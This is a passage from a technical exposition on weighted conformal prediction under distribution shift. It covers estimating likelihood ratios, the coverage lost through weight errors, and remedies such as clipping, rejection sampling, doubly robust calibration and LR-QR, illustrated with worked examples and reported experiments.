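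At the largest shift tested, the calibration and deployment means were two standard deviations apart. An input one standard deviation beyond the deployment mean, on the side away from the calibration data, is 55 times as likely in deployment as in calibration. Getting a finite prediction set for that input would take about 490 calibration examples, almost five times the largest sample tested.

Ying and colleagues prove that coverage among finite sets is at least 1 − α/F, where F is the probability that a set is finite. If half the sets are finite and the target is 90%, the guaranteed coverage among them is only 80%. A matching upper bound shows that coverage is close to 1 − α/F in large samples when w has a finite variance. They recommend judging the method by the share of finite sets and the coverage among them. Leaving out the new case's weight would make every set finite, but some sets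 would then be based on almost no evidence from the calibration data.

Calibration data from several sources can help if their inputs cover different parts of the deployment distribution. Ying and colleagues select a few sources using unlabelled data, build a prediction set from each at a stricter level (α divided by the number of sources), and keep the answers that all the sets contain. The combined set is finite if any one of the individual sets is. Choosing the shortest interval for each case would break the coverage guarantee. Their other method pools the sources before weighting.

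### Where the ratio really is known

The likelihood ratio is known when someone designed the sampling. Suppose a tax office audits 20% of large companies and 2% of small ones, chosen at random within each size. To build prediction sets for all companies from the audited ones, the office weights each audit by the inverse of its sampling rate. Only the relative weights matter, so it can use 1 for large companies and 10 for small ones. Randomized experiments similarly fix the probability of each treatment, which a later section uses.

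A likelihood ratio over many inputs sometimes depends on only one of them. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals whose patients differ in the frequency of one characteristic, such as sex. Assuming the other inputs have the same distribution within each sex at both hospitals, the likelihood ratio for a patient is the ratio of the hospitals' proportions of patients of that sex, even if each record contains thousands of other measurements.

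Protein design is a more elaborate case. An engineer measures a library of protein sequences, trains a model to predict a property such as brightness, and samples new sequences that the model rates highly. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that the engineer often knows the distributions of both the library and the new sequences, because the engineer chooses the random mutation scheme that generates the library and the rule for sampling new sequences.

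### When the model chooses its own inputs

In the design problem, the distribution of new sequences depends on the training data through the fitted model, while the relation between sequence and brightness stays fixed. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

Split conformal prediction avoids the difficulty if the calibration examples are not used to train the model or choose the sequences. The design distribution is then fixed given the training data, so the ordinary weights apply.

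With only a few hundred measurements, setting some aside for calibration can noticeably weaken the model. Fannjiang and colleagues therefore extend full conformal prediction, which sets none aside. If data point i were the new case, the engineer would have trained on all the other points and might have sampled from a different distribution. The weight of point i is therefore the likelihood ratio for the design distribution that training on those other points would have produced. This requires refitting the model for each point and, in general, for each candidate answer, although there are faster methods for ridge regression and Gaussian processes.

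They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with measured brightness, using 96 to 384 variants for training. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But when the design rule strongly favoured high predictions and training data were scarce, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data.

A second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, used a neural network and 10,000 separate calibration examples. Coverage was again close to 90%. Almost no prediction sets were infinite under mild design rules, but more than 17% were under the most aggressive one. An engineer can use the share of infinite sets to decide how far to move from the original library.

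Many systems repeat the cycle, adding each result to the data before choosing the next input. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, start from the most general form of the card argument: for any joint density f, the probability that card i came last is the sum of f over all orders that end with card i, divided by its sum over all orders. Using these probabilities as weights guarantees coverage without any form of exchangeability. But the user must know f and, with 20 calibration examples, evaluate it for 21! (about 5 × 10¹⁹) orders.

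Repeated selection makes the problem easier because much of f cancels. If the distribution of answers for a given input never changes, only the probabilities of choosing each input remain, and the system sets those itself. With 100 initial examples and 10 steps, the exact sum still has more than 10²⁰ terms, which is too many to compute. Prinster and colleagues keep only the factors for the most recent steps, and keeping three steps leaves about 1.3 million terms. These weights are approximate, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

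In protein experiments with a neural network, keeping three or four steps maintained the target coverage over all 10 rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below it. The method also maintained coverage over 70 rounds of active learning, which selects the inputs with the most uncertain predictions for labelling. Some protein intervals were infinite. Limiting how strongly the system could favour particular inputs made them finite without losing coverage, but it also restricted exploration.

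*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that likelihood ratios computed separately for each observation do not account for the dependence that adaptive choices create. Weights built from these ratios can therefore be wrong even when the probability of each choice is known. Even without this dependence, the ratio may be hard to compute. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this difficulty, especially in high-dimensional spaces, as the main obstacle to using such methods in practice.

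## Estimating the likelihood ratio, and what its errors cost

Without a designed sample, users have to estimate the likelihood ratio. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough. The estimate replaces w in weighted conformal prediction, and its errors can make coverage differ from the target.

### Three estimators

A popular method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose the user pools m inputs from P with m′ inputs from Q, and the classifier gives each input x a probability c(x) of having come from Q. If these probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives

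w(x) = (m/m′) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

In the two-group example with samples of equal size, a hard case has probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 of having come from deployment, and a routine case has probability 0.5/1.4 = 0.36. The corresponding odds, 5 and 0.56, are the true likelihood ratios.

Least-squares importance fitting estimates the ratio directly. Among a chosen family of functions g, it finds the one that minimizes

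(g(x₁)² + … + g(xₘ)²) / 2m − (g(x′₁) + … + g(x′ₘ′)) / m′,

where x₁, …, xₘ come from P and x′₁, …, x′ₘ′ from Q. The aim is a small squared error ½E_P(g − w)², which seems to require knowing w. But w enters only through a constant and the term E_P(g × w), which equals the average of g under Q, so the two samples are enough. For the two groups, the weight g of a hard case minimizes 0.1 × g²/2 − 0.5 × g in large samples, which gives g = 5.

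Kernel mean matching weights the old inputs so that the weighted averages of many of their features match the unweighted averages for the new inputs. A kernel function lets it match a very large set of features without listing them. It returns a list of weights rather than a function, so the user has to run it on the calibration inputs or fit a function to the weights.

### Keeping the samples apart

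The card argument behind weighted conformal prediction treats the ratio as a fixed function, so the calibration examples should not be used to estimate it. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, fit the weights on the same data as the model and keep the calibration data for the scores. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, uses three independent samples: labelled training data, labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployment inputs. The user chooses the model, score, ratio and all tuning settings using the training data and deployment inputs before using the calibration data. The cases to be predicted should also be separate from the deployment inputs used for fitting.

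This separation is easy to arrange because the training inputs can supply the sample from P. As Pournaderi points out, fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs as well would require a guarantee that holds for every ratio the estimator could return.

A flexible classifier trained on the calibration inputs may memorize that they came from the old distribution, which drives their weights towards zero. A new input keeps an ordinary weight, so its share of the total can easily exceed α. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome.

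### What an error costs

Let ŵ be the estimated ratio, rescaled so that its average under P is 1. Lei and Candès bound the loss of coverage in terms of the error in ŵ, using a three-step argument.

1. The weights ŵ are the correct likelihood ratio for some distribution Q̂, the one obtained by reweighting P by ŵ. If new cases came from Q̂, weighted conformal prediction would cover at least 1 − α of them.
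2. New cases actually come from Q. Coverage is the probability of an event, so moving from Q̂ to Q changes it by at most the total variation distance between the two.
3. That distance is half the average absolute difference between the two ratios.

Hence

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½E_P|ŵ − w|.

The bound holds for any model and any relation between inputs and answers, as long as that relation does not change. Lei and Candès also prove a matching upper bound for scores without ties. It has an extra term that shrinks as the calibration set grows, provided the weights are not too heavy-tailed.

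Suppose that in the two-group example the user estimates that 30% of deployment cases are hard, when the true figure is 50%. The estimated weights are 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for routine cases and 3 for hard ones, in place of 0.56 and 5. Half the average absolute error is

½ × (0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.2,

so the guaranteed coverage is 70%. The actual threshold solves 0.7 + 0.3 × t/2 = 0.9, which gives t = 1.33 and coverage of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.33/2 = 83%. This poor estimate still recovers about two thirds of the 19 points that the shift had cost. An error of the same size in the other direction, 70% instead of 50%, has the same bound but raises coverage to 93%.

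A user can't calculate the bound because it contains the unknown w. It is more useful for showing that a good estimator needs a small average error under P.

### Two easy cases

In the experiment on aircraft wing noise, Tibshirani and colleagues also ran weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights. Coverage averaged 91.0%, almost the same as with the true weights (90.8%). The problem suited estimation well because there were only five inputs, the two distributions overlapped, and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the inputs, which is the form that logistic regression fits.

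Lei and Candès estimated weights by gradient boosting in simulations with 10 or 100 inputs and 1,000 examples. Only treated examples had usable answers, and the chance of treatment rose from 25% to 50% with the first input. Coverage was almost exactly at the 95% target throughout. However, the true weights varied only by a factor of two. The total variation distance between the treated examples and the whole population is about 0.09, so even equal weights could not have lowered coverage by more than about 9 percentage points. The result shows that estimating weights with 100 inputs need not harm coverage, but it is weak evidence about strong shifts.

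### Separation, sparse regions and many inputs

A classifier that separates the two samples perfectly gives odds of zero to every old input and infinite odds to every new one, and the prediction sets then contain every possible answer. Sometimes this is right, because the new inputs lie where P has no data. But a single uninformative column, such as a date or a record number, can also cause perfect separation. In the supply-chain data, few sales document numbers recur from one period to the next, so a classifier could separate the periods by that field alone. Dropping such a column helps only if the distribution of the answer given the remaining inputs is the same in both periods.

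Separation can also result from having too few examples. If there are at least as many input variables as pooled examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the samples, even when both come from the same distribution. A penalty on the coefficients keeps the weights finite, but their size then depends as much on the strength of the penalty as on the data.

Overfitting can be severe even where the two distributions overlap, if P has very few points in a region that matters under Q. Wang and Goel (2026) construct an example in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*. Under P, the inputs are uniform on the unit cube. Under Q, a share θ of the inputs comes from a small cube of volume v in one corner, and the rest come from P. The total variation distance is θ(1 − v), which never exceeds θ. But the likelihood ratio, which is 1 − θ outside the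 small cube, is 1 − θ + θ/v inside it and grows without limit there as v approaches 0.

If θ = 0.1 and v = 0.0001, the distance is 0.1, and the ratio is 0.9 outside the corner and about 1,001 inside. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, there is a 90% chance that none of the old inputs falls in the corner, while about 100 of the new ones do. Suppose the user fits a ratio with one value inside the corner and one outside, and requires it to average 1 under P. When the corner contains no old inputs, every increase in the value inside it improves the least-squares objective. The fitted value there is therefore the largest allowed, 10,000, and the value outside is zero. Q̂ then lies entirely in the corner, its distance from Q is 0.9, and the bound gives no guarantee.

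The score in this example is the largest coordinate of the input, so the corner has the lowest scores. An unweighted threshold would cover 91% of deployment cases, and weighting by the fitted ratio does worse. If the ratio were not required to average 1, the fitted weight would be infinite in the corner and about right elsewhere, so one new case in ten would get an infinite set and the error would not affect the rest.

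Even with the true ratio, coverage can fall far below the target for some calibration sets. With 100 calibration points, there is a 1% chance that one falls in the corner. That point then carries about 92% of the total weight and lowers the threshold for cases outside the corner to its own low score, so coverage falls to about 10%. Average coverage over all calibration sets stays at the target, but that doesn't help a user who has drawn one of these sets.

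Errors also add up across inputs. Suppose there is no shift, the inputs are independent and standard normal, and the user fits a logistic regression to 1,000 old and 1,000 new observations. Each true coefficient is zero, but its estimate has a standard error of about 0.045. With 10 inputs, the fitted weights typically imply a Q̂ at a total variation distance of about 0.06 from Q. With 100 inputs, the distance is about 0.18, so the bound allows an unnecessary correction to reduce coverage by about 18 percentage points.

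### The wrong model, the wrong cap and the wrong shift

If the family of ratios being fitted leaves out the true one, a larger sample does not remove the resulting error. Suppose a single input is normally distributed with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 1 in calibration and 1.3 in deployment. The logarithm of the true ratio is then quadratic in the input, but a logistic regression with only a linear term gives every point the same weight. If the score of each true answer equals the input's distance from zero, coverage at a 90% target falls to 79%. Wang and Goel can estimate the other sources of error in their method and raise the coverage target to compensate, but they cannot estimate the error from a misspecified family.

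Many users cap large weights to keep a few points from dominating. Tibshirani and colleagues did so as a numerical precaution. A cap makes the threshold more stable but moves Q̂ back towards P. In the two-group example, a cap of 3 lowers coverage from 90% to 87%, and a cap of 1 lowers it to 74%, little better than no correction.

Too high a cap can also fail. Wang and Goel tested several on the iWildCam photographs, using 20 old and 20 new camera locations in each of 30 trials and a target of 80%. Average coverage stayed close to the target for the smaller caps but fell well short at caps of 40 and 80. Cross-validation is an unreliable guide to the choice, because the least-squares objective contains the squares of the weights. A few large ones can decide the result, and the chosen cap changes from one random split to the next. (The next section describes a way of clipping that comes with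 a guarantee.)

The most serious mistake is to assume covariate shift when the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In Choi's example, a sensor measures an outcome that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in the calibration data, and adds normal noise with variance 1. In deployment, the average reading rises from 0 to 2 with the same spread. Under covariate shift, the average outcome has risen to 1 and the best prediction from a reading z is still z/2. If instead the sensor responds to outcomes as before and the outcomes have risen, their average is 2 and the best prediction is z/2 + 1. The readings have the same distribution in both cases. Assuming covariate shift in the second case gives intervals that cover 59% of outcomes instead of 90%, even with a perfect estimate of the input ratio.

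Choi also tested both assumptions on real data, predicting carbon monoxide levels from five cheap sensors and the weather. The table gives average coverage over 50 random splits of the days, with a 90% target.

| Calibration and deployment periods | No correction | Weights for covariate shift | Weights for a stable sensor | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, then weekends | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
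| Spring, then autumn | 75.1% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| One spring, then the next | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

Both kinds of weights helped with the mild shift between weekdays and weekends. For the larger shifts, they recovered little coverage or made it worse, while recalibrating on labels from deployment brought coverage close to the target. Choi cannot say whether the weights failed because the sensors aged, the models were wrong, the periods overlapped too little, or the four weather categories were too coarse.

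### Errors that do not reach the scores

The Lei–Candès bound counts every error in the weights, even those that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Pournaderi therefore replaces the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the score distributions under Q and Q̂. This distance can be much smaller, because errors cancel when the weights are too high for some inputs and too low for others with the same scores. In the two-group example, where the estimate is 30% instead of 50%, the distance is 0.1, so the guarantee rises from 70% to 80%.

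Pournaderi measured both errors in a simulation with five inputs, only one of which shifted. The largest true ratio was 4.07 and the coverage target was 90%. The last column shows how much the target must be raised to guarantee 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets of 2,000 examples. This increase does not account for the score-level error itself.

| Estimator | Inputs from each distribution | Total variation error | Score-level error | Largest weight | Rise in target (points) |
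|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 250 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Logistic regression | 4,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Kernel density ratio | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 36 | 19.6 |

The score-level errors are close to the limit of what the simulation could resolve, so their order means little, but all are far below the total variation errors. The kernel estimate was poor, yet most of its error lay in directions that did not affect the scores, so the weighted threshold behaved much as it would have with the true weights. The kernel estimate's largest weight, 36, still ruled out a guarantee for individual calibration sets. The guarantee would require raising the 90% target by 19.6 points, past 100%, and only prediction sets that contain every answer meet such a requirement.

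This is a good reason not to be too alarmed by a large error in the ratio, and it helps explain why estimated weights often work better than the bound suggests. But it offers little reassurance about any particular deployment. Calculating the score-level error requires the distribution of scores under Q, which can't be obtained without deployment labels or the true ratio. The error also changes with the model and the score. In the corner example, where the score depends directly on the input, the overfitted weights have a score-level error of 0.9, the same as their total variation error.

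### Noise that more calibration data cannot remove

Choi calculates the cost of estimation exactly in a case where nothing else goes wrong. Outcomes are normal with variance 1, and each sensor reading is a quarter of the outcome plus normal noise with variance 1. The sensor is stable, the user knows how it works and knows P, and the calibration set is infinitely large. The user estimates only the distribution of outcomes in deployment, from 2,000 unlabelled readings. (This is label shift for a numerical outcome, so the weights depend on the outcome and not on the reading.)

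Coverage is 89.86% against a target of 90% if the user estimates only the mean of the outcomes, but drops to 83.86% if the user also estimates their variance. To estimate the variance, the user subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the readings and divides by 0.25², which multiplies any sampling error by 16. The variance of 2,000 readings has a standard error of about 0.034, so the estimated outcome variance has a standard error of about 0.54, while the true outcome variance is 1.

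In simulations of this design, increasing the number of calibration examples from 1,500 to 96,000 raised coverage only from 83.6% to 83.8%. More deployment inputs would help, since the coverage gap is inversely proportional to their number in large samples. The same figures hold when the outcomes have not shifted, so an unnecessary correction can lower coverage by 6 points. Estimating fewer quantities is often better, provided the omitted ones have not changed much.

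### Checks on the estimated weights

Several checks need only unlabelled inputs. The user should run them on inputs that played no part in fitting the ratio.

A histogram of the weights shows whether a few points dominate. It should include deployment inputs as well as old ones. In the corner example fitted without the constraint, every old input has a weight of about 0.9, and only new inputs have infinite weights. A histogram cannot show whether a large weight is an error or a true feature of the shift. The largest weight in a sample may also be smaller than the largest that will occur in use.

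The effective sample size summarizes the same information in one number. A low value is a sign of unstable thresholds, but a high value doesn't show that the weights are right. For the two groups, the true weights give an effective sample size of 36% of n, the wrong weights, based on 30% hard cases, give 69%, and no weights give 100%.

Checking balance tests the accuracy of the weights more directly. If the weights are right, weighted averages of the calibration inputs should match unweighted averages of the deployment inputs, apart from sampling error. The wrong weights in the two-group example fail this check, because hard cases make up 30% of the weighted calibration data and 50% of deployment. The check covers only the features the user compares. In the example where the standard deviation rose to 1.3, the means match exactly, so only comparing spreads or whole distributions would reveal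 the problem. It is also useful to compare the model's predictions and stated confidence, which are more likely than most features to be related to the scores.

A user who estimates the ratio with a classifier can also compute the classifier's loss on held-out inputs. For samples of equal size, predicting 0.5 for every input gives a log loss of 0.693. A classifier that does worse has fitted noise, and equal weights would probably be safer. A loss near zero means that the samples hardly overlap, so weighting will work poorly even if the classifier is accurate. Between these extremes, the loss is insensitive to errors in the largest weights. Raising the corner weight from 1,001 to 10,000, with the other weight left correct, increases the expected loss by less than 0.0001, because the classifier's probability changes only from 0.999 to 0.9999.

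These checks use no labels, so the correct input ratio in Choi's sensor example would pass all of them even though coverage was 59%. Labels for just 50 randomly chosen deployment points would be enough to reveal a coverage loss of that size.

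## Methods that limit the damage from a bad likelihood ratio

A bad estimate of the likelihood ratio moves the weighted calibration data away from Q, and a few very large weights can make the threshold unstable. The methods in this section reduce one or both of these problems. They all assume covariate shift, so none corrects for a change in the distribution of the answer given the input.

### Capping the weights during the fit

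Wang and Goel assume that the user can name a family of functions that contains the true ratio w. Their method has three steps.

1. Choose a cap B, replace every function g in the family by min(g, B), and fit the ratio by least squares within this capped family.
2. Average the fitted weights over fresh inputs from P. The true ratio has mean 1, so 1 minus this average estimates how much weight the cap has removed. This quantity is the clipping bias.
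3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the fitted weights, at a target of 1 − α plus the clipping bias plus an allowance for sampling error.

The clipping bias is also the most coverage that the cap can cost, so the higher target makes up for it.

Capping the ratio during the fit can give a very different result from capping it afterwards. In the corner example of the previous section, the overfitted ratio was 10,000 in the corner and zero elsewhere. Capping it at 10 afterwards does not change the zeros, so the corner still holds all the weight. If the cap applies during the fit, the fit cannot raise the corner's weight above 10 by shrinking the others, so it gives the other inputs approximately their correct weight of 0.9.

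The method suits ratios that are very large on a very small set. Suppose that inputs are uniform on (0, 1) in calibration and that w(x) = 1/(2√x). This ratio has infinite variance. It exceeds a value u with probability 1/(4u²), so the clipping bias is

∫ from B to ∞ of 1/(4u²) du = 1/(4B).

Capping the likelihood ratio at 10 therefore introduces a bias of only 2.5 percentage points. In the worst case, where the score is highest for inputs near zero, an unweighted 90% threshold fails to cover any input below 0.1. These inputs make up √0.1 = 32% of deployment, so coverage is 68%. In the same case, a cap of 10 with the target raised to 92.5% gives 90.2% coverage.

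The correction can also raise the target more than necessary. In the two-group example, a cap of 4.5 lowers the mean weight to 0.95. Without a higher target, coverage would be 89.4%, a loss of only 0.6 points, but the correction raises the target to 95% and coverage to 94.7%. A cap of 4 or less would raise the target to 100% or more, although the loss in coverage is small. If the ratio is known, Pournaderi raises the target only by the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the capped weights represent, which is 2.6 points instead of 5 for a cap of 4.5.

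Wang and Goel prove that coverage lies between the target and a stated upper limit for most calibration sets, whatever the variance of w. The proof requires impractically large samples, such as about 140 million labelled examples for a cap of 10, a sampling error of 0.01 and 95% confidence. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why capping helps than for guaranteeing coverage on a particular dataset.

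The experiments are more encouraging. In the iWildCam test, coverage averaged well below the 80% target with unweighted conformal prediction, but close to it with ordinary weighting, capped weighting and a regularized quantile regression (described below). Coverage varied least between trials with capped weighting, but it fell short when the cap was too high, as the previous section noted.

Wang and Goel suggest choosing the cap by adding a penalty of λB√(d/m) to the least-squares objective, where d is the number of inputs and m is the sample size. In a simulation with 200 inputs, λ = 0.5 gave a nearly optimal cap at every sample size from 50 to 500, even though the optimal cap changed with the sample size. The user still has to choose λ, and one simulation is weak evidence that 0.5 works elsewhere.

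### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

Even with the true ratio, the weighted threshold falls below its target coverage for about half of calibration sets. A user who applies one threshold for years may prefer a guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets. The methods below provide such a guarantee if the user knows w and its maximum.

Park, Dobriban, Lee and Bastani use rejection sampling, which Pournaderi describes. This method keeps each calibration example with probability w divided by the maximum of w, where w is the likelihood ratio. The kept examples are independent draws from the test distribution Q, so the user can calibrate on them as if there had been no shift.

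In the two-group example, this keeps every hard case and one routine case in nine, or about 200 of 1,000 examples. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of 12 or fewer misses among 200 would be 3%, and the chance of 13 or fewer would be 6%. For 95% confidence, the user therefore sets the threshold so that exactly 12 of the kept scores exceed it, which gives an average coverage of 93.5%.

Pournaderi instead keeps every example with its weight and raises the target by a margin γ. The proof needs only one concentration inequality.

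1. Let q be the score that a fraction α of deployment scores exceed. A threshold with too little coverage must lie below q.
2. The calibration scores up to the threshold hold at least 1 − α + γ of the total weight. If the threshold is below q, the scores below q hold at least that much too, although their expected share is only 1 − α.
3. So a sum of independent terms, one for each example, has strayed from its mean by at least γ. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the terms, bounds the probability of this.

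The variance depends on the likelihood ratio among the deployment cases that the prediction sets miss. These cases make up a fraction α of deployment, so their average ratio is at most the average over the fraction α with the largest ratios. In the earlier example of a rare subgroup (0.05% of calibration and 1% of deployment), this bound is 5.2 at α = 5%, while the maximum ratio is 21. Rejection sampling depends on the maximum ratio, so it discards about 95% of the data.

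For the two groups, the tail average and the maximum are both 5, and rejection sampling does better. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula raises the target from 90% to 95.4%, while rejection sampling reaches the same confidence with an average coverage of 93.5%. For small α, Pournaderi estimates that the raised target gives narrower sets than rejection sampling if the tail average is below about 45% of the maximum.

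Capping the ratio can help both methods. The table shows how much wider each interval is than a weighted interval with no safety margin, for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. In the second shift, one normally distributed input moves by one standard deviation, and the maximum ratio is 33.

| Shift and number of calibration examples | Raised target | Rejection sampling | Raised target, capped | Rejection sampling, capped | No weights, stricter target |
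|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup, 2,000 | 19% | 37% | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| Rare subgroup, 5,000 | 10% | 18% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Rare subgroup, 20,000 | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 7% |
| Normal shift, 2,000 | 40% | 75% | 38% | 28% | Impossible |
| Normal shift, 5,000 | 18% | 24% | 18% | 15% | Impossible |
| Normal shift, 20,000 | 8% | 10% | 8% | 7% | Impossible |

Differences of a point or two are within the simulation error. The method in the last column ignores the ratio and calibrates to a stricter coverage target. The rare-subgroup shift has a total variation distance of only 0.01, so 96% coverage on the old data guarantees at least 95% on the new. With up to 5,000 examples, it matches the best weighted method. It fails for the normal shift, where the distance is 0.38.

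On four public datasets with artificial shifts, capped rejection sampling gave the narrowest valid intervals under every strong shift. On the wine quality dataset, its intervals were 35% wider than those with no margin, while intervals from the capped version of the raised target were 42% wider. Capped rejection sampling therefore seems the better default with a few thousand calibration examples or fewer.

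Its main drawback is that the result depends on which examples the random draw keeps, whereas the weighted threshold always gives the same result for the same data. Pournaderi reran the uncapped version 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 from the rare-subgroup example, and coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, so two analysts with the same data could report noticeably different intervals.

The raised target also requires the tail average, which the user may have to estimate from unlabelled inputs. If the user has 10,000 of these and uses half to choose settings and half to certify the result, the second half contains about 2.5 members of the rare subgroup on average. With 5,000 calibration examples, allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate increases the extra width from 10% to 29%. With a million unlabelled inputs, the extra width is 12%.

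If w is an estimate, any error in w that affects the scores weakens the guarantee, and the user cannot measure that error. A reliable range for w at every input avoids this problem. The method then gives scores up to a candidate threshold the lowest weights in their ranges and scores above it the highest. For example, if the user knows only that hard cases make up between 40% and 60% of deployment, the threshold in a large sample rises from 1.6 to 1.72. That threshold covers 93% of cases if the true share is 50% and 92% if it is 60%.

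### A second model to correct the first

Doubly robust calibration adds a model of the scores, m(t, x), which estimates the probability that the score is at most t when the input is x. Averaging m over unlabelled deployment inputs gives an estimate of the coverage of a threshold t without weights, but an error in m leads directly to an error in coverage. The weighted calibration data can correct much of that error.

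Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed one such method, and Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed another. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) write in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* that the coverage error of both methods is bounded by the product of the estimation error in the likelihood ratio and the estimation error in the model of the scores.

The standard construction shows where the product comes from. Let m̂ and ŵ be the estimates, and let 1{S ≤ t} equal 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The estimated coverage of t is

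E_Q[m̂(t, X)] + E_P[ŵ(X) × (1{S ≤ t} − m̂(t, X))].

The second term measures how far the score model is off on labelled data. Given the input, 1{S ≤ t} averages m, so this term equals E_P[ŵ(m − m̂)]. The first term equals E_P[w m̂], and the true coverage is E_P[w m]. Subtracting the truth from the estimate leaves

E_P[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂)].

If either estimate is exactly right, the coverage error is zero. If both have typical errors of 0.1, it is at most about 0.01.

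Suppose that in the two-group example the weights assume 30% hard cases instead of 50%, and the score model takes hard scores to be uniform on [0, 1.8] instead of [0, 2]. The weights alone give 83% coverage, and the score model alone gives 86%. Using both gives a threshold of 1.53 and 88.3% coverage. The weight for hard cases is 3 instead of 5, so the weighting corrects three fifths of the score model's error.

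The guarantee holds only in large samples, and the product of two large errors may not be small. A very large estimated weight can still cause problems because it multiplies any remaining error in the score model.

### Learning thresholds without using weights

Joshi and colleagues avoid weighting the calibration scores at all. Their method, LR-QR, learns a threshold function h(x), so that different inputs can have different thresholds. It starts from the pinball loss, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and α for each unit by which it falls short. The best constant threshold under this loss is the 1 − α quantile. LR-QR chooses the function h and a number β to minimize

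E_P[pinball loss of h] + λ × (E_P[β²h²] − 2E_Q[βh]).

The penalty needs only unlabelled inputs. It equals E_P[(βh − w)²] apart from a constant, so it pulls h towards a scalar multiple of the likelihood ratio w. The penalty is twice the least-squares objective from the previous section, applied to βh. LR-QR therefore fits the ratio in a sense, but it never uses the fitted values as weights, so one extreme value cannot dominate a weighted quantile.

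The coverage guarantee follows from the conditions for a minimum. Suppose that the family of threshold functions is linear and contains w. At the minimum, adding a small multiple of w to h does not change the objective to first order, which gives

coverage = 1 − α + 2λβ × E_P[(w − βh)w].

The best β also makes E_P[(w − βh)h] zero, so the last factor equals E_P[(w − βh)²]. This factor cannot be negative, and β is positive when the thresholds are positive, so coverage is at least 1 − α. If the family does not contain w, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most the root-mean-square distance from w to the nearest function in the family.

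The two groups show why λ should not be too large. With λ = 0 and a free threshold for each group, the method returns 0.9 and 1.8, which are the best separate thresholds. As λ grows, the ratio of the thresholds approaches 0.56 to 5, and the thresholds approach 0.8 and 7.2. At that limit, average coverage is still 90%, but coverage is only 80% for routine cases, and the threshold for hard cases is far above the highest possible score.

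The penalty is useful when there are many inputs and few labels, because the pinball loss alone would overfit. Joshi and colleagues show in theory that the best λ is larger when there are many unlabelled inputs relative to labelled examples. They choose λ by cross-validation without deployment labels, picking the value for which the conditions for a minimum hold best on held-out data.

One test of LR-QR used RxRx1, a collection of microscope images in which a model must identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. The shift comes from differences between laboratory experiments. Each of 14 experiments served in turn as the deployment data, with the other 13 used for calibration. Coverage differed from the 90% target by an average of 1.6 percentage points for LR-QR, 2.6 for doubly robust calibration, 4.0 for weighted conformal prediction, 5.3 for a worst-case method and 5.4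 with no correction. LR-QR's prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so its smaller error did not come from enlarging them.

Results are mixed on a second dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities and is used to predict violent crime rates. The methods are calibrated on communities where a given racial group's share of the population is at or below the median, then tested on the rest. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with a linear model, LR-QR's coverage stayed closest to the target. When Wang and Goel repeated the test with a neural network, coverage fell far below the target on the split by Black population, both for LR-QR and for weighting with low caps. Ordinary weighting and weighting with high caps did better on that split, but their coverage varied widely on other splits.

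Wang and Goel suggest that the family of ratios may have been wrong. Another explanation is that the test splits the data at the median of a variable, which leaves no overlap in that variable, so no finite likelihood ratio exists for the full set of inputs. The results are therefore better evidence about extrapolation than about estimating a ratio.

### Weights by group

A user can also estimate far fewer quantities. Bhattacharyya and Barber assume that P and Q contain the same groups in different proportions, and that the distribution within each group is the same in both, as in the earlier example of two hospitals. The user then has to estimate only each group's share of the inputs in P and Q. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, the weight for hard cases in the two-group example has a standard error of about 10%. This error does not depend on how many other features each case has.

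Without a cap, a group with no calibration inputs would have an infinite weight. Wang and Goel show that their capped fit gives each group a weight equal to the ratio of the shares or B, whichever is smaller. If the data have no natural groups, a clustering algorithm can create them.

The method fails if the inputs also shift within groups. For example, a hospital might weight its patients by whether they are over 60. If most older patients in the calibration data were in their sixties and most new ones are in their eighties, the weighted group shares will match those of the new patients, but coverage may still be too low. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer examples from which to estimate each weight.

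### Withholding predictions where overlap is poor

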